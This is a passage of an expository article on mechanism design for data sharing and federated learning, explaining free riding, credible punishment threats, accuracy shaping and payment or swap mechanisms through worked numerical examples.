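# Credible punishment threats in data-sharing mechanisms

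## Why shared data invites free riding, and what a threat must do

A data-sharing mechanism is a set of rules under which several parties put data into a common pool and each get something back: the data itself, an estimate computed from it, or a model trained on it. Hospitals, genomics laboratories and advertising companies already share data in arrangements of this kind. Data suits them because it is non-rivalrous, which means that any number of parties can use the same records without using them up. Someone still has to collect the records, though, and collecting costs money. A party that expects to receive everyone else's records in any case has little reason to gather its own. Economists call this free riding, and it can shrink a pool to almost nothing, as Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan showed in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022). (Federated learning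 is a way for many parties to train one model together, usually through a central server.)

Punishment threats are one remedy. Whoever runs the pool announces beforehand that a party that contributes too little will get back a worse model, less data, or nothing. If the parties believe the threat, they contribute, and the punishment never takes place. Whether they should believe it is less clear, because punishing often leaves the punisher worse off, and by the time there is anything to punish, the threat has already failed to prevent free riding.

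The parties are *agents*, whether firms, clinics or laboratories. The *coordinator* runs the pool and decides what each agent gets back; papers also use the terms server, principal or planner for this role. The *mechanism* is the announced rule linking what agents contribute to what they receive.

### Twenty-five agents and one mean

In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) study what is roughly the simplest version of the problem that still has all its difficulties. Every agent wants to estimate the mean of the same normal distribution (a bell curve) and can draw observations from it at a fixed cost each. An agent's *loss* is its expected squared error plus what it spent on data.

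The average of N independent observations has an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation. An agent that collects n points itself, and can use N points in all, therefore has a loss of σ²/N + cn, where c is the cost of a point. (Chen and colleagues measure the error in the worst case over all possible true means. Otherwise an agent could collect nothing, guess 7, and have a loss of zero whenever the truth happened to be 7.)

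Take 25 agents, a standard deviation of 10 and a cost of 0.01 per point. The loss is then 100/N + 0.01n.

Suppose first that an agent works alone, neither giving data to the pool nor receiving any from it. It should collect data until the next point would cost more than the reduction in expected error it brings. The 100th point lowers the expected error by 0.0101 and costs 0.01, so it is just worth collecting. The 101st lowers the error by only 0.0099, so it is not. The agent therefore stops at 100 points (in general, σ/√c), with an error of 1, a collection cost of 1 and a total loss of 2.

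In a pool, each point improves all 25 agents' estimates. The agents' total loss is 25 × 100/N + 0.01N, which is smallest when N is 500, or 20 points per agent. The contribution that minimises total loss is called the *efficient contribution*, and with m agents it is σ/√(cm) points each. At 20 points, each agent has an error of 0.2, a collection cost of 0.2 and a loss of 0.4. Each agent collects a fifth of the points it would collect alone and has a fifth of the loss.

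If one agent collects nothing while the other 24 keep to their 20 points, it still has 480 points to use, so its error is 100/480, or 0.208, and it has no collection cost. Its loss is about half of the 0.4 it would have had by doing its share. The 20 points it skipped would have cost it 0.2 and reduced its own error by only 0.008, because most of their value would have gone to the other agents. Each of those agents' losses rises only from 0.4 to 0.408, and the sum over all 25 rises from 10 to 10.008. A single free rider therefore does almost no damage, but the damage grows when the other 24 reason the same way.

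The efficient pool is thus not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why equilibrium matters. If all the agents expected a pattern that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would rather do something else, so they could not all go on expecting it.

If the coordinator shares everything with everyone, the agents collect only 100 points in total at equilibrium, the same number a single agent would collect for itself. An extra point is worth more than its 0.01 cost to the agent that collects it only while the total is below 100. If the agents split the 100 points evenly, they collect 4 each, and each has an error of 1, a collection cost of 0.04 and a loss of 1.04. The losses sum to 26, against 10 in the efficient pool. Uneven splits are also equilibria.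 If one agent collects all 100 points, it has a loss of 2 while the other 24 collect none and have a loss of 1 each, which also sums to 26.

| Situation | Points the agent collects | Points it can use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Efficient pool | 20 | 500 | 0.4 |
| Free riding while the others collect 20 | 0 | 480 | 0.208 |
| Unconditional sharing, even split | 4 | 100 | 1.04 |

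Karimireddy and colleagues get a starker result in a model where agents' costs differ. Only the agent with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects exactly as much as it would have alone. They give the example of a law that makes developers of self-driving cars share their driving data. The developers would collect less, until each was using about as much data as before the law. If the problem is too expensive for any developer to attempt alone, unconditional sharing produces no data, even though the group could easily afford it.

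### A rule that excludes nobody

The simplest threat is exclusion. An agent gets everyone else's data if it submits at least 20 points and nothing otherwise. Chen and colleagues prove that the efficient pool is a Nash equilibrium under this rule if agents cannot make up data.

Suppose the other 24 agents each submit their 20 points. If the remaining agent also collects and submits 20, its loss is 0.4. Collecting a 21st point would add 0.01 to its loss, while the better estimate would subtract only 0.0004, so it has no reason to collect more. If it submits fewer than 20, it has only its own data, and its best option is to collect 100 points, for a loss of 2. It can no longer collect nothing and have a loss of 0.208. The rule also satisfies *individual rationality*, the property that no agent is worse off in the mechanism than working alone, since 0.4 is less than 2.

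So all 25 agents submit 20 points and the coordinator never excludes anyone. The threat of exclusion still affects how much data each agent collects, because the agent compares what it would get by submitting 20 points with what it would get by submitting fewer. The coordinator's rule determines the second amount even if no one ever submits fewer. Without the rule, the pool would fall from 500 points to 100. Karimireddy and colleagues, whose mechanism lowers the accuracy of the model an agent receives instead of excluding the agent, write that their threat is "never actually invoked" at equilibrium.

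In a real data pool, a list of past punishments is poor evidence of whether a threat is working. The list would be empty if the threat deterred everyone, but also if nobody had been tempted to free ride. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what agents would contribute without the punishment rule.

The exclusion rule includes a promise to share data as well as a threat to withhold it. An agent that collects 20 points and then receives nothing has a loss of 5.2, far worse than if it had ignored the pool and worked alone from the start. It will submit its 20 points only if it expects the coordinator to share the other 480. A coordinator known for turning everyone away would therefore get no data, even though its threat of exclusion would be credible.

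The rule does not guarantee the good outcome. If every agent expects the others to submit nothing, each collects 100 points for itself and none gains by being the only one to submit. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's loss is 2. In the 25-agent example, this equilibrium is fragile. An agent that already has 100 points loses nothing by submitting them, and once one other agent has submitted 20, an agent can submit 80 points of its own and reduce its loss to 1.8. The bad equilibrium is a more serious problem when the task is too expensive for anyone to tackle alone, because then nobody has data to offer. Karimireddy and colleagues think agents are unlikely to get stuck there, since all of them would do better elsewhere, and suggest that the platform could rule it out by committing to collect some data itself. Myerson is less ready to assume that people will leave a bad equilibrium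 merely because a better one exists. He argues that the outcome depends on which equilibrium everyone expects, and that a public recommendation by somebody with standing can change that expectation. Announcing that each agent should submit 20 points partly serves this purpose, apart from any punishment.

### Threats off the path of play

Exclusion in this example is an *off-equilibrium threat*, a punishment specified for choices that nobody makes at equilibrium. To test for a Nash equilibrium, one changes one party's choice, holds everyone else's plans fixed, and checks whether that party gains. This test doesn't check whether the coordinator would actually carry out the plan to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes this gap in terms of the path of play, the sequence of moves that the players actually make. Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what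 happens off that path, even though what would happen there is often the reason the players stay on it.

Suppose the coordinator wants to minimize the sum of all 25 agents' losses and can decide at the end who gets what data. If one agent contributes nothing and the coordinator shares the pool with it anyway, the losses sum to 10.008. If the coordinator excludes that agent, the agent has to collect 100 points of its own, and the losses sum to 11.8. The coordinator would rather share, so an agent that anticipates this collects nothing.

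"Everyone submits 20, and the coordinator excludes anyone who does not" is still a Nash equilibrium here. No agent gains by changing its choice, given the coordinator's threat, and the coordinator loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if an agent did deviate, the coordinator would not exclude it. Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, called such threats empty.

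In 1965 Reinhard Selten, who shared that prize, had devised the test that removes them. His prize lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten 1994), sets it out formally. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation in which a player might have to move, including situations that never arise. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is an equilibrium whose plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame, so carrying out any threat in it would be the best thing to do if the time came. According to the abstract of Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the purpose is to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames nobody reaches.

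To find such an equilibrium, one works backwards from the last decision. In the example, the coordinator decides last and shares with everyone. The agents know they will receive the data whatever they contribute, so the pool ends up with 100 points, the same as without the threat.

Selten was careful about how much to read into results like this. When two people play a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does) for a known number of rounds, neither ever cooperates in the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Yet experienced subjects in his laboratory cooperated until shortly before the end. Subgame perfection is a test of whether a threat makes sense for a punisher with given aims, but real punishers may have other aims and may be angry.

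The question of how to make such a threat believable is older than Selten's test, and Myerson argues that it helped prompt the test. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone giving a warning tells the other side what they would want to do anyway, as when a householder says he will call the police on a trespasser. Someone making a threat says they will do something they would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. For the threat to be believable, they need what Schelling calls commitment.

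*Commitment*, for a data pool, is an arrangement that makes the coordinator follow the announced rule even when it would rather not. Schelling gives several everyday examples. A time lock on a bank vault means that a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager, and many universities forbid teachers to change a grade once they have recorded it. One can also stake one's reputation on a threat, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the business to somebody whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. These devices all remove a choice or make one of the options much worse for the person choosing. If the coordinator has no decision left to make after a breach, backward reasoning cannot undermine the threat, and exclusion is credible even if the coordinator would prefer not to carry it out.

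A *credible threat* is one that the punisher would carry out if the occasion arose, because it would want to or because it could not avoid it. Both data-sharing papers make their threats credible by assuming commitment. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the designer publishes the rule in advance and the rule then runs. Karimireddy and colleagues let agents decide whether to join but not bargain over the terms, and they guarantee that the server "truthfully executes the protocol". This assumption is reasonable for software that nobody can alter, but much less obviously so for a consortium of hospitals with a steering committee.

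### Size, visibility and execution

A threat can fail in three ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A threat deters free riding only if the punished agent ends up worse off than if it had contributed. In the example, a free rider can cut its loss from 0.4 to 0.208, so the punishment must raise it back above 0.4. Giving the free rider 250 points would leave its loss at exactly 0.4, so the coordinator must give it fewer than that; with 200 points, the loss is 0.5. Exclusion raises the loss to 2, far more than necessary. A coordinator that cannot levy fines has no harsher punishment than exclusion, because an agent can always leave and work alone. How much exclusion raises an agent's loss depends on how good the pool is. Exclusion doubles the loss in an efficient pool of four agents, where each has a loss of 1, and multiplies it by five in a pool of 25.

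Schelling's reasoning suggests that a coordinator can threaten severe punishment as long as people believe the threat, since a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. He says that threatening expensive imprisonment for overtime parking would be superfluous, but that the threat would be too large only if its size stopped people from believing it.

Schelling advises attaching threats to visible acts, even when the act is not what one really cares about. A coordinator cares whether agents have collected data, but it sees only how many points they submit. The count is enough if agents can be trusted to submit real data. Otherwise, an agent can submit 20 invented numbers, receive the other agents' 480 points, discard its own and have a loss of 0.208, while the other agents average the invented numbers into their estimates. Raising the punishment does not help, because the coordinator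 cannot see the fabrication. Chen and colleagues address this by comparing each agent's submission with the others'.

Agents must also know the minimum acceptable contribution and what will happen if they fall short of it. If the coordinator keeps some discretion over what counts as adequate, agents will guess, probably rightly, that it will use that discretion to avoid a confrontation.

A punishment threat is credible only if someone would have a reason to carry it out. The punisher may be the coordinator, an outside body with a contract to enforce, or the other agents, if they will meet the offender again and can refuse to share next time. All of them face the problem Schelling describes. Once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves a purpose, and both sides have an interest in finding a way to call it off. The coordinator with 10.008 on one side and 11.8 on the other is in this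 position.

A larger threat can be less likely to be carried out. For a coordinator that cares about every agent's loss, excluding a free rider adds 1.79 to the total loss, while giving it only 200 data points adds 0.29. Both punishments are large enough to deter free riding, but the coordinator needs much less resolve to carry out the smaller one.

The threat is hardest to believe when an agent falls just short of the required contribution. If an agent brings 19 points, one too few, each of the others loses only 0.0004, yet the rule shuts the agent out altogether. It is hard to imagine a committee doing that. Schelling discusses the same weakness in foreign aid. A donor that threatens to end all assistance over any misuse of funds may not be believed, whereas small cuts for small misuses are easy to believe, and if the recipient doubts them at first, the donor can carry out a few with little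 harm. He recommends breaking a large threat into a series of small ones wherever the offence is a matter of degree, as collecting too little data is. A small penalty is enough here, because an agent that is one point short saves a little under 0.01, and withholding 23 of the other agents' 480 points wipes out that saving.

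## Degrading the model of those who contribute too little

Under the exclusion rule, an agent that contributes 19 points instead of 20 loses access to the whole pool. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a gradual penalty instead, which they call *accuracy shaping*. Their coordinator returns a model to every agent, and makes it more or less accurate depending on how much the agent contributed. They designed the mechanism to collect as much data as possible, and it collects so much that the agents end up no better off than if the pool had never existed.

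### Accuracy minus cost

An agent in this model wants accuracy and has to pay for data. Its *utility* is the accuracy a(m) of a model trained on m points, a number between 0 and 1, minus a cost c for each point it collects:

u(m) = a(m) − cm

Utility moves in the opposite direction to loss, so higher is better. The cost can represent money spent on labelling or the risk an agent takes by revealing its records. Accuracy stays at zero up to some minimum amount of data, because ten driving records are worth nothing to a carmaker that has to pass a safety inspection. Beyond that minimum, each additional data point improves accuracy by less than the one before.

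The paper's running example simplifies a standard bound from learning theory. Accuracy is A − 2√(k/m), where m is the number of data points, A is the limit of accuracy with unlimited data, and k measures how hard the task is. An agent working alone collects data until one more point would add less accuracy than it costs. This stand-alone amount, m*, is ∛(k/c²), where c is the cost per point.

For example, with a ceiling of 0.9, a difficulty of 1 and a cost of 0.001 per point, the stand-alone amount is 100 points. These give an accuracy of 0.7 at a cost of 0.1, for a utility of 0.6.

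Some tasks are too expensive for an agent to attempt alone, and the paper's two limits for these both appear to be misprints. The accuracy formula reaches zero at m = 4k/A², so that is the minimum useful dataset, but the paper gives 4A²/k. The paper correctly gives utility at the stand-alone amount as A − 3∛(kc), which is positive only when c is below A³/27k, but it prints this limit as A³/3k, nine times as much. With a ceiling of 0.9 and a difficulty of 1, the correct cost limit is 0.027 and the printed one is 0.243. At a cost of 0.064 per point, which the printed limit allows, the best positive amount for a lone agent to collect is 6.25 points. These would cost 0.4 in total and give an accuracy of 0.1, so the agent would do better to collect nothing.

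The correction doesn't affect the theorems. It also fits a later condition in the paper, that a group of at least 32ck/A³ agents can manage a task too expensive for any one of them. This condition requires two agents just above the corrected limit but would require eleven just above the printed one, which is odd for a task that one agent could supposedly almost manage.

### Catastrophic free-riding

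In ordinary federated learning, the coordinator trains one model on all the contributed data and gives it to every agent. Karimireddy and colleagues call the result *catastrophic free-riding*, in which only the agent that can collect data most cheaply does so, and it collects no more than it would alone.

The agent with the lowest cost stops collecting when one more record would add less accuracy than it costs. Every other agent gets those records for free, and one more record of its own would add the same accuracy at a higher cost, so it collects none. A more expensive agent cannot share the work either, because if the total were low enough for it to gain from collecting another record, the cheapest agent would gain from collecting several more and would do so first.

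This argument does not depend on the number of agents. With the numbers above and a cost of 0.001, the pool holds 100 points whether there are ten agents or ten thousand.

### The three pieces of the rule

Each data point an agent is given replaces one it would have collected itself, so an agent that would have collected 100 points will collect only 60 if it is given 40. The coordinator therefore has to make the extra data depend on the agent's own contribution, and the rule does this in three parts.

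An agent that contributes no more than m*, the amount of data it would collect on its own, gets a model exactly as good as its own data would have produced. It needs no incentive to collect these points because it would have collected them anyway.

Past m*, the accuracy the agent receives rises linearly as a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*), where ε is a very small positive number. On its own, the agent would stop at 100 points, because the 101st adds 0.00099 to accuracy and costs 0.001. Under the rule, the coordinator raises the gain from the 101st point, and from each later point on the line, to slightly more than 0.001. Each point then leaves the agent better off by ε, so it has no reason to stop along the line.

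The line ends where it reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data, because the coordinator has no better model to give. The contribution at that point is m^max. An agent that contributes more than m^max gets the full model, but its extra points improve that model by less than they cost.

With 25 agents and the numbers above, m^max is about 276 points each. The pool holds some 6,900 points, accuracy is 0.876, and each agent's cost is 0.276. Adding more agents would raise the contribution towards 300 points but never past it. An agent working alone has an accuracy of 0.7, and the ceiling is 0.9, so joining the pool can raise its accuracy by at most 0.2. At a cost of 0.001 per point, that gain would offset the cost of 200 points beyond the 100 it would collect alone.

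The same arithmetic holds for any k and c in this example. Each agent contributes at most three times its stand-alone amount, and the paper proves a lower bound of one and a half times for groups of three or more. That bound is loose, since solving the equation exactly gives a factor of 2 for two agents, 2.23 for three and 2.76 for twenty-five.

### Why no rule extracts more

The paper proves that no other rule that meets two conditions can collect more data. The first is feasibility, meaning that the coordinator never promises a model better than the whole pool could produce. The second is a strong form of individual rationality: whatever an agent contributes, the model it gets back is at least as good as one trained on its own data alone.

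With the other agents' contributions held fixed, no individually rational rule can persuade an agent to contribute more than m^max. The agent could stop at m*, where individual rationality guarantees it an accuracy of at least a(m*). To contribute more, it must receive enough extra accuracy to cover the cost of the extra points, so the rule has to put it on or above a line that starts at a(m*) and rises by c per point. Accuracy shaping uses the same line, apart from ε. The pool's accuracy starts above this line at m* but climbs more slowly, so the two cross only once, and beyond m^max the line lies above any accuracy the pool can deliver.

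Karimireddy and colleagues make this argument with slopes, and say that a rival rule would have to give a contributor more than c in return for every data point. Their argument doesn't need this claim, which isn't true of every rule. Exclusion, for example, gives nothing for most points and then a large reward for the last one. Comparing only the two ends, as above, covers such rules as well.

A second step extends the argument from one agent to all of them. When the others contribute more, the pool's accuracy improves, so the line meets it at a larger contribution and the agent's best contribution rises. If agents start at any equilibrium of a rival rule and the rule changes to accuracy shaping, each wants to contribute at least as much as before, which makes the others want to contribute at least as much again. Contributions can't grow without limit, because accuracy never exceeds 1 and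 no agent will accept a cost above that. They settle at an equilibrium in which nobody contributes less than under the rival rule. The amount collected there is the *data-maximising contribution*, the most that agents can be induced to contribute while still willing to take part.

### The remark called "Credible threat"

The phrase "never actually invoked", quoted in the previous section, comes from a remark headed "Credible threat" directly after this theorem. There, Karimireddy and colleagues say that agents will "fully utilize the combined data" because of "a threat that free-riding will be punished".

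This means that every agent contributes at least what it would have collected alone and receives the model trained on everyone's data, so nobody ever receives the inferior models along the sloping line. Withholding data is wasteful because data can be copied for free, and here the coordinator gets the incentive effect of withholding without the waste. The threat is credible only because commitment is assumed, since the remark contains no argument that the coordinator would really hand over a worse model.

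The coordinator must be able to produce a worse model on demand. The simplest way is to train on a subset of the data, and another is to add noise to the finished model. *Aequa* (2025) offers a tidier method that uses slimmable networks, which are neural networks that still work, slightly less well, at only part of their full width. The coordinator trains a single network and gives each agent a version whose width matches its contribution.

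### Too much data

The rule also applies to the 25 agents from the previous section, who each collect 100 points and have a loss of 2 when working alone. This example uses error instead of accuracy, so past 100 points the coordinator must lower an agent's error by slightly more than 0.01 for each point the agent adds. The table shows what one agent gets for various contributions when the other 24 contribute the equilibrium amount, leaving out ε.

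| Points the agent collects | Points it can use in all | Error | Collection cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 190 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 198 | 4,950 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 250 | 5,002 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.52 |

The agents settle at about 198 data points each, nearly ten times the efficient contribution of 20. The last point added to the pool costs 0.01 and lowers the sum of the 25 errors by only about 0.0001.

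The losses sum to 50, the same as if each agent had worked alone. Under unconditional sharing, which the threat was supposed to improve on, they sum to 26, so the threat leaves the agents with nearly twice the losses that free riding does. The gap between the efficient contribution and what the rule extracts also widens as the group grows. With 4 agents, the efficient contribution is 50 points and the rule extracts 187. With 100 agents, the figures are 10 and just under 200.

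The problem is how much the coordinator demands, since the threat itself deters perfectly, is believed by assumption, and never has to be carried out. Exclusion shows this even more plainly. Suppose the coordinator shares the pool with any agent that submits at least x points and shuts out the rest. For every x from 4 to about 198, it is then a Nash equilibrium for all agents to submit x, sustained by the same threat of going back to a loss of 2. The agents keep all the gains from pooling when x is 20 and none when x is 198. Full contribution without punishment therefore shows that the threat works, but not that the amount contributed is sensible.

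The column of 2s in the table also shows that an agent is nearly indifferent among contributions between 100 and 198 points, and only ε gives it a reason to contribute more. If the coordinator had set the line for a cost of 0.01 but the agent's real cost were 0.0101, and ε were smaller than the 0.0001 difference, the agent would drop back to about 100 points. The coordinator therefore has to know the costs precisely, though the same paper has a version for costs the coordinator cannot observe.

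### Who gets the surplus

Karimireddy and colleagues state as a theorem that each agent's utility under the rule equals its utility when working alone. They present this partly as a virtue. An agent with lower costs does better alone, so it also does better under the rule, and every agent keeps its incentive to find cheaper ways of collecting data. All the surplus from working together goes into more data and a more accurate model, which they say benefits the people who use the model.

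They defend maximising data on the grounds that it will "arguably" bring the greatest long-term welfare, even if free access to existing data is better in the short term. This is plausible in their own example. A government that wants safe self-driving cars cares about passengers and pedestrians, who do not take part in the mechanism, and it may be willing to sacrifice the manufacturers' gains for their sake.

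In the 25-agent example, the argument requires many outsiders. Going from 20 points each to 198 adds 40 to the agents' total loss and lowers the error from 0.2 to 0.02. If each outsider cares about the error as much as an agent does, the extra data is worth collecting only if there are more than 220 outsiders. About 2,450 people, agents included, would have to depend on the estimate for 198 points per agent to be the best amount for everyone together. A road-safety model easily has that many people depending on it, but a few laboratories measuring something for their own use do not. A coordinator that applied this rule to the laboratories would take away all the benefit they get from pooling their data.

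### When nobody could start alone

Accuracy shaping can also produce a model where unconditional sharing would produce none. With the ceiling still at 0.9 and the difficulty at 1, a cost of 0.1 per point is well above the limit of 0.027, so no agent would start alone. The stand-alone amount is therefore zero, and the sloping line starts from the origin. With five agents, the line meets the pool at 5 points each. The 25 points together give an accuracy of 0.5, which exactly equals each agent's cost, so the agents again gain nothing.

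In this range, the difficulty of the task determines how many agents are needed but has little effect on how much data they collect. Once the group is large, accuracy is near its maximum whatever k is, and each agent spends nearly the whole value of the model on data. Karimireddy and colleagues see the same pattern in simulations with up to thousands of agents, where the total amount of data is proportional to the number of agents and inversely proportional to its cost.

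If the pool is empty, the coordinator has nothing to offer, so everyone contributing zero is also a Nash equilibrium. The paper notes this in a remark, although an earlier theorem states that the equilibrium is unique. The proof shows only that each agent has a single best contribution given what the others do, and that some equilibrium collects at least as much data as any rival rule. Neither fact rules out a second equilibrium with less data. When every agent would collect something on its own, the pool can't collapse to zero, because each agent collects its first m* points regardless of what the others do.

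The paper's hope that agents would leave this equilibrium on their own is weak here, since each of the five would gain only about ε even if they all left together. Its other remedy, a platform that collects some data itself, is more reliable, and the amount can be small. If the platform contributes 5 points, just enough to lift accuracy above zero, an agent can gain by adding a fraction of a point, which makes it worthwhile for the others to add more. Contributions rise until each agent contributes about 5.5 points. The punishment has no effect until there is something to withhold, so someone has to supply the first data without being threatened.

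### Estimators that improve over time

Karimireddy and colleagues' rule assumes that everybody knows how accurate a model is, but in many studies nobody does. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2024), in *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference (Extended Version)*, adapt the rule to research that pools records to learn how variables affect one another, such as how particular genes affect an illness. Because the true effects are unknown, they use the estimate from the whole pool as the benchmark. An agent's estimate scores well if it agrees with the pooled one about the causal effects between pairs of variables.

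Filter and colleagues also spread the rule over time. At every step, each agent collects a fixed batch of data, submits it and gets an estimate back. The agent continues while the average rate of improvement in its estimates covers the cost of a batch. The coordinator first returns the estimate that the agent's own data would give. From the step at which the agent would have stopped if working alone, the coordinator returns an estimate just good enough to cover the cost of another batch. When the pool can no longer supply that much improvement, the agent gets the full pooled estimate. This rule has the same three pieces, with time steps in place of data points, and they prove that it is also data-maximising.

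In the original rule, though, the agents choose their contributions once, go straight to the final stage, and never see an inferior model. Here every agent passes through the middle stage and works with estimates kept deliberately poor by withholding data, until it has supplied nearly all the data it can be made to supply. A hospital consortium that ran this would withhold better estimates of treatment effects from its own members for most of the project. The agents also don't look ahead. They stop when recent improvement no longer makes it worthwhile to continue, so a series of rewards keeps them contributing, rather than a distant punishment that they foresee and avoid.

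Filter and colleagues offer a second version for coordinators who want to treat agents fairly. It adds a bonus to the improvement each agent receives, based on how much its data improves the estimates of the groups it could join. Agents with valuable data get good estimates sooner and so stop contributing sooner, which means this version no longer maximises data. Both versions assume that costs are known and agents are honest.

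### Giving the surplus back in money

Karimireddy and colleagues rule out payments for simplicity. Several later papers allow them, which in principle lets a coordinator return the surplus to the agents.

In *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the coordinator profits from the model, keeps a fixed share of the profit, and pays out the rest at a flat rate for each point an agent contributes beyond its stand-alone amount. It also makes the accuracy line less steep by the same amount, so if it pays r per point, accuracy only has to rise by c − r + ε per point. When agents value accuracy linearly, the two changes cancel and each agent is back at its stand-alone utility. The flatter line reaches the pooled model's accuracy at a higher contribution, so the payments bring in more data but the agents gain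 nothing from them. Agents can keep part of the gain if each further increase in accuracy is worth more to them as it nears 100%. The paper adds this case on the grounds that going from 98% to 99% is worth more than going from 48% to 49%.

In image classification experiments with 16 devices, Bornstein and colleagues report contributions up to four orders of magnitude larger than those under a version of the 2022 rule. Part of the increase comes from the assumed payoff, because an agent that values the last percent of accuracy so highly collects far more data even when it works alone.

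Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025) aim for reciprocity in *You Get What You Give*. Zero-sum payments between agents make each agent's total benefit equal to its *Shapley value*, a measure of what the agent adds, averaged over all the smaller groups it might have joined. This prevents agents from taking much from the pool while adding little. But Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) prove in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that this also makes agents collect too much data. An extra record is worth much more to a group of two than to a group of twenty-five, so averaging over groups of every size pays the agent more for the record than it is worth to the actual group.

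Alkarmi and colleagues compare this with an older idea from the economics of public goods, which they call the Externality mechanism. It refunds each agent's collection cost and then charges the agent for all the data it uses, priced per point at what one more point would be worth to it. At every equilibrium the agents contribute the efficient amount. In the 25-agent example, each agent would collect 20 points, get back its 0.2 and pay 0.2 for the use of 500 points at 0.0004 each. The refund and the charge would cancel, and each agent would have a loss of 0.4. With identical agents, the payments, like the threats, influence behavior through what would happen if an agent acted differently.

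This requires a more elaborate procedure, in which agents propose everyone's contributions and the prices. The proof requires that at least three agents benefit from each agent's data. Reciprocity also fails when agents differ, because some then get less than their Shapley value.

### Swapping one for one

Many of the parties that most need to pool data cannot use payments. Hospitals may face legal limits on selling patient records, and research funders often forbid treating data as a commercial asset. For such parties, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose a simple contract in which every pair of agents swaps data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts collected. If one agent has 30 points and the other 12, each gives the other 12.

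Suppose each of the 25 identical agents collects 20 points. An agent that collects 19 saves 0.01 but receives one point less from each of the other 24, which raises its error by slightly more than 0.01. An agent that collects 21 spends another 0.01 and gains only that one point, because nobody else has a 21st point to swap. Each agent therefore stays at 20, the efficient contribution, and has a loss of 0.4. The coordinator can reach this outcome without knowing any costs, because when agents are alike and collect equal amounts, an agent that gives up one point loses 25 points of data, and those 25 points are worth as much to it as its one point is worth to the whole group.

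The punishment is also small, in proportion to the offence, so nobody has to decide to exclude a colleague over one missing record. In the previous section, withholding 23 points was enough to cancel the gain from contributing one point too few, and this contract withholds 24.

Any lower common amount, down to 4 points, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that raises its amount alone has nobody to swap the extra points with. Hakim and colleagues prove that a highest equilibrium always exists, that every agent likes it at least as well as any other equilibrium, and that no other set of collection amounts under the contract, equilibrium or not, would make one agent better off without making another worse off. To find it, they start with the agent that would stop collecting soonest even if everyone matched it, fix that agent's amount, and repeat the step for the rest.

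Suppose one of the 25 agents has a cost of 0.04 per point and the others still have 0.01. The higher-cost agent stops at 10 points and the others at about 20. It receives 10 points from each of them, and its loss is 0.8, compared with 4 if it worked alone. It doesn't receive their remaining points, although copying them would cost nothing. So with unequal agents some data is withheld at equilibrium, whereas under accuracy shaping with known costs everyone ends up with the full model.

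The contract alone doesn't get agents to the highest equilibrium if costs are private. A coordinator has to ask the agents what data costs them and what it is worth to them, then work out how much each should collect and announce the amounts. Hakim and colleagues show that agents will answer truthfully if the coordinator can enforce these amounts, or even if it can only exclude agents that fall short and give no credit for anything beyond the announced amount. If it can only recommend amounts, agents may lie. An agent can pretend to want little data so that the others are told to collect more, then collect more than it said it would and swap for the others' extra data.

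## When agents differ in costs or in the data they need

In accuracy shaping, the threat goes unused because the coordinator fits the rule to each agent's cost, but the coordinator often doesn't know that cost. Firms may treat the way they gather data as a trade secret, and an agent that gains by misstating its costs will probably do so. In an appendix, Karimireddy and colleagues work out what a coordinator should do if it knows only that an agent's cost is either low or high, and how likely each is. Under the resulting rule, some agents receive a worse model at equilibrium even though they complied with the rule.

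### One schedule for two costs

This example uses the accuracy formula from the previous section, with a ceiling of 0.9 and a difficulty of 1. A low-cost agent again has a cost of 0.001 per point, so its utility when working alone is 0.6. A high-cost agent has a cost of 0.008 per point. Working alone, it collects 25 points, which gives it an accuracy of 0.5 and a utility of 0.3. If the other agents have contributed 10,000 points in total, the full model has an accuracy of about 0.88, regardless of how much one more agent adds.

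A coordinator that knew each agent's costs could require 73 points from the high-cost agent and 280 from the low-cost one, and give both the full model. If the coordinator cannot tell them apart, the low-cost agent does better by posing as a high-cost agent. It collects only 73 points, at a cost of 0.073, and still gets the full model. Its utility rises from 0.6 to 0.81, and the coordinator receives 207 fewer points.

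Under the hidden-cost rule, every agent faces the same schedule. Up to 25 points, an agent gets a model as good as its own data would produce. From 25 to 43 points, accuracy rises by slightly more than 0.008 per point, enough to keep a high-cost agent collecting. From 43 to 280 points, it rises by only slightly more than 0.001 per point, so a high-cost agent stops at 43 and a low-cost agent keeps collecting. From 280 points on, an agent gets the full model.

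| Coordinator's approach | Agent | Points collected | Accuracy received | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known costs, separate lines | Low-cost | 280 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| | High-cost | 73 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hidden costs, four-piece schedule | Low-cost | 280 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| | High-cost | 43 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Hidden costs, 73 points from everyone | Low-cost | 73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | High-cost | 73 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

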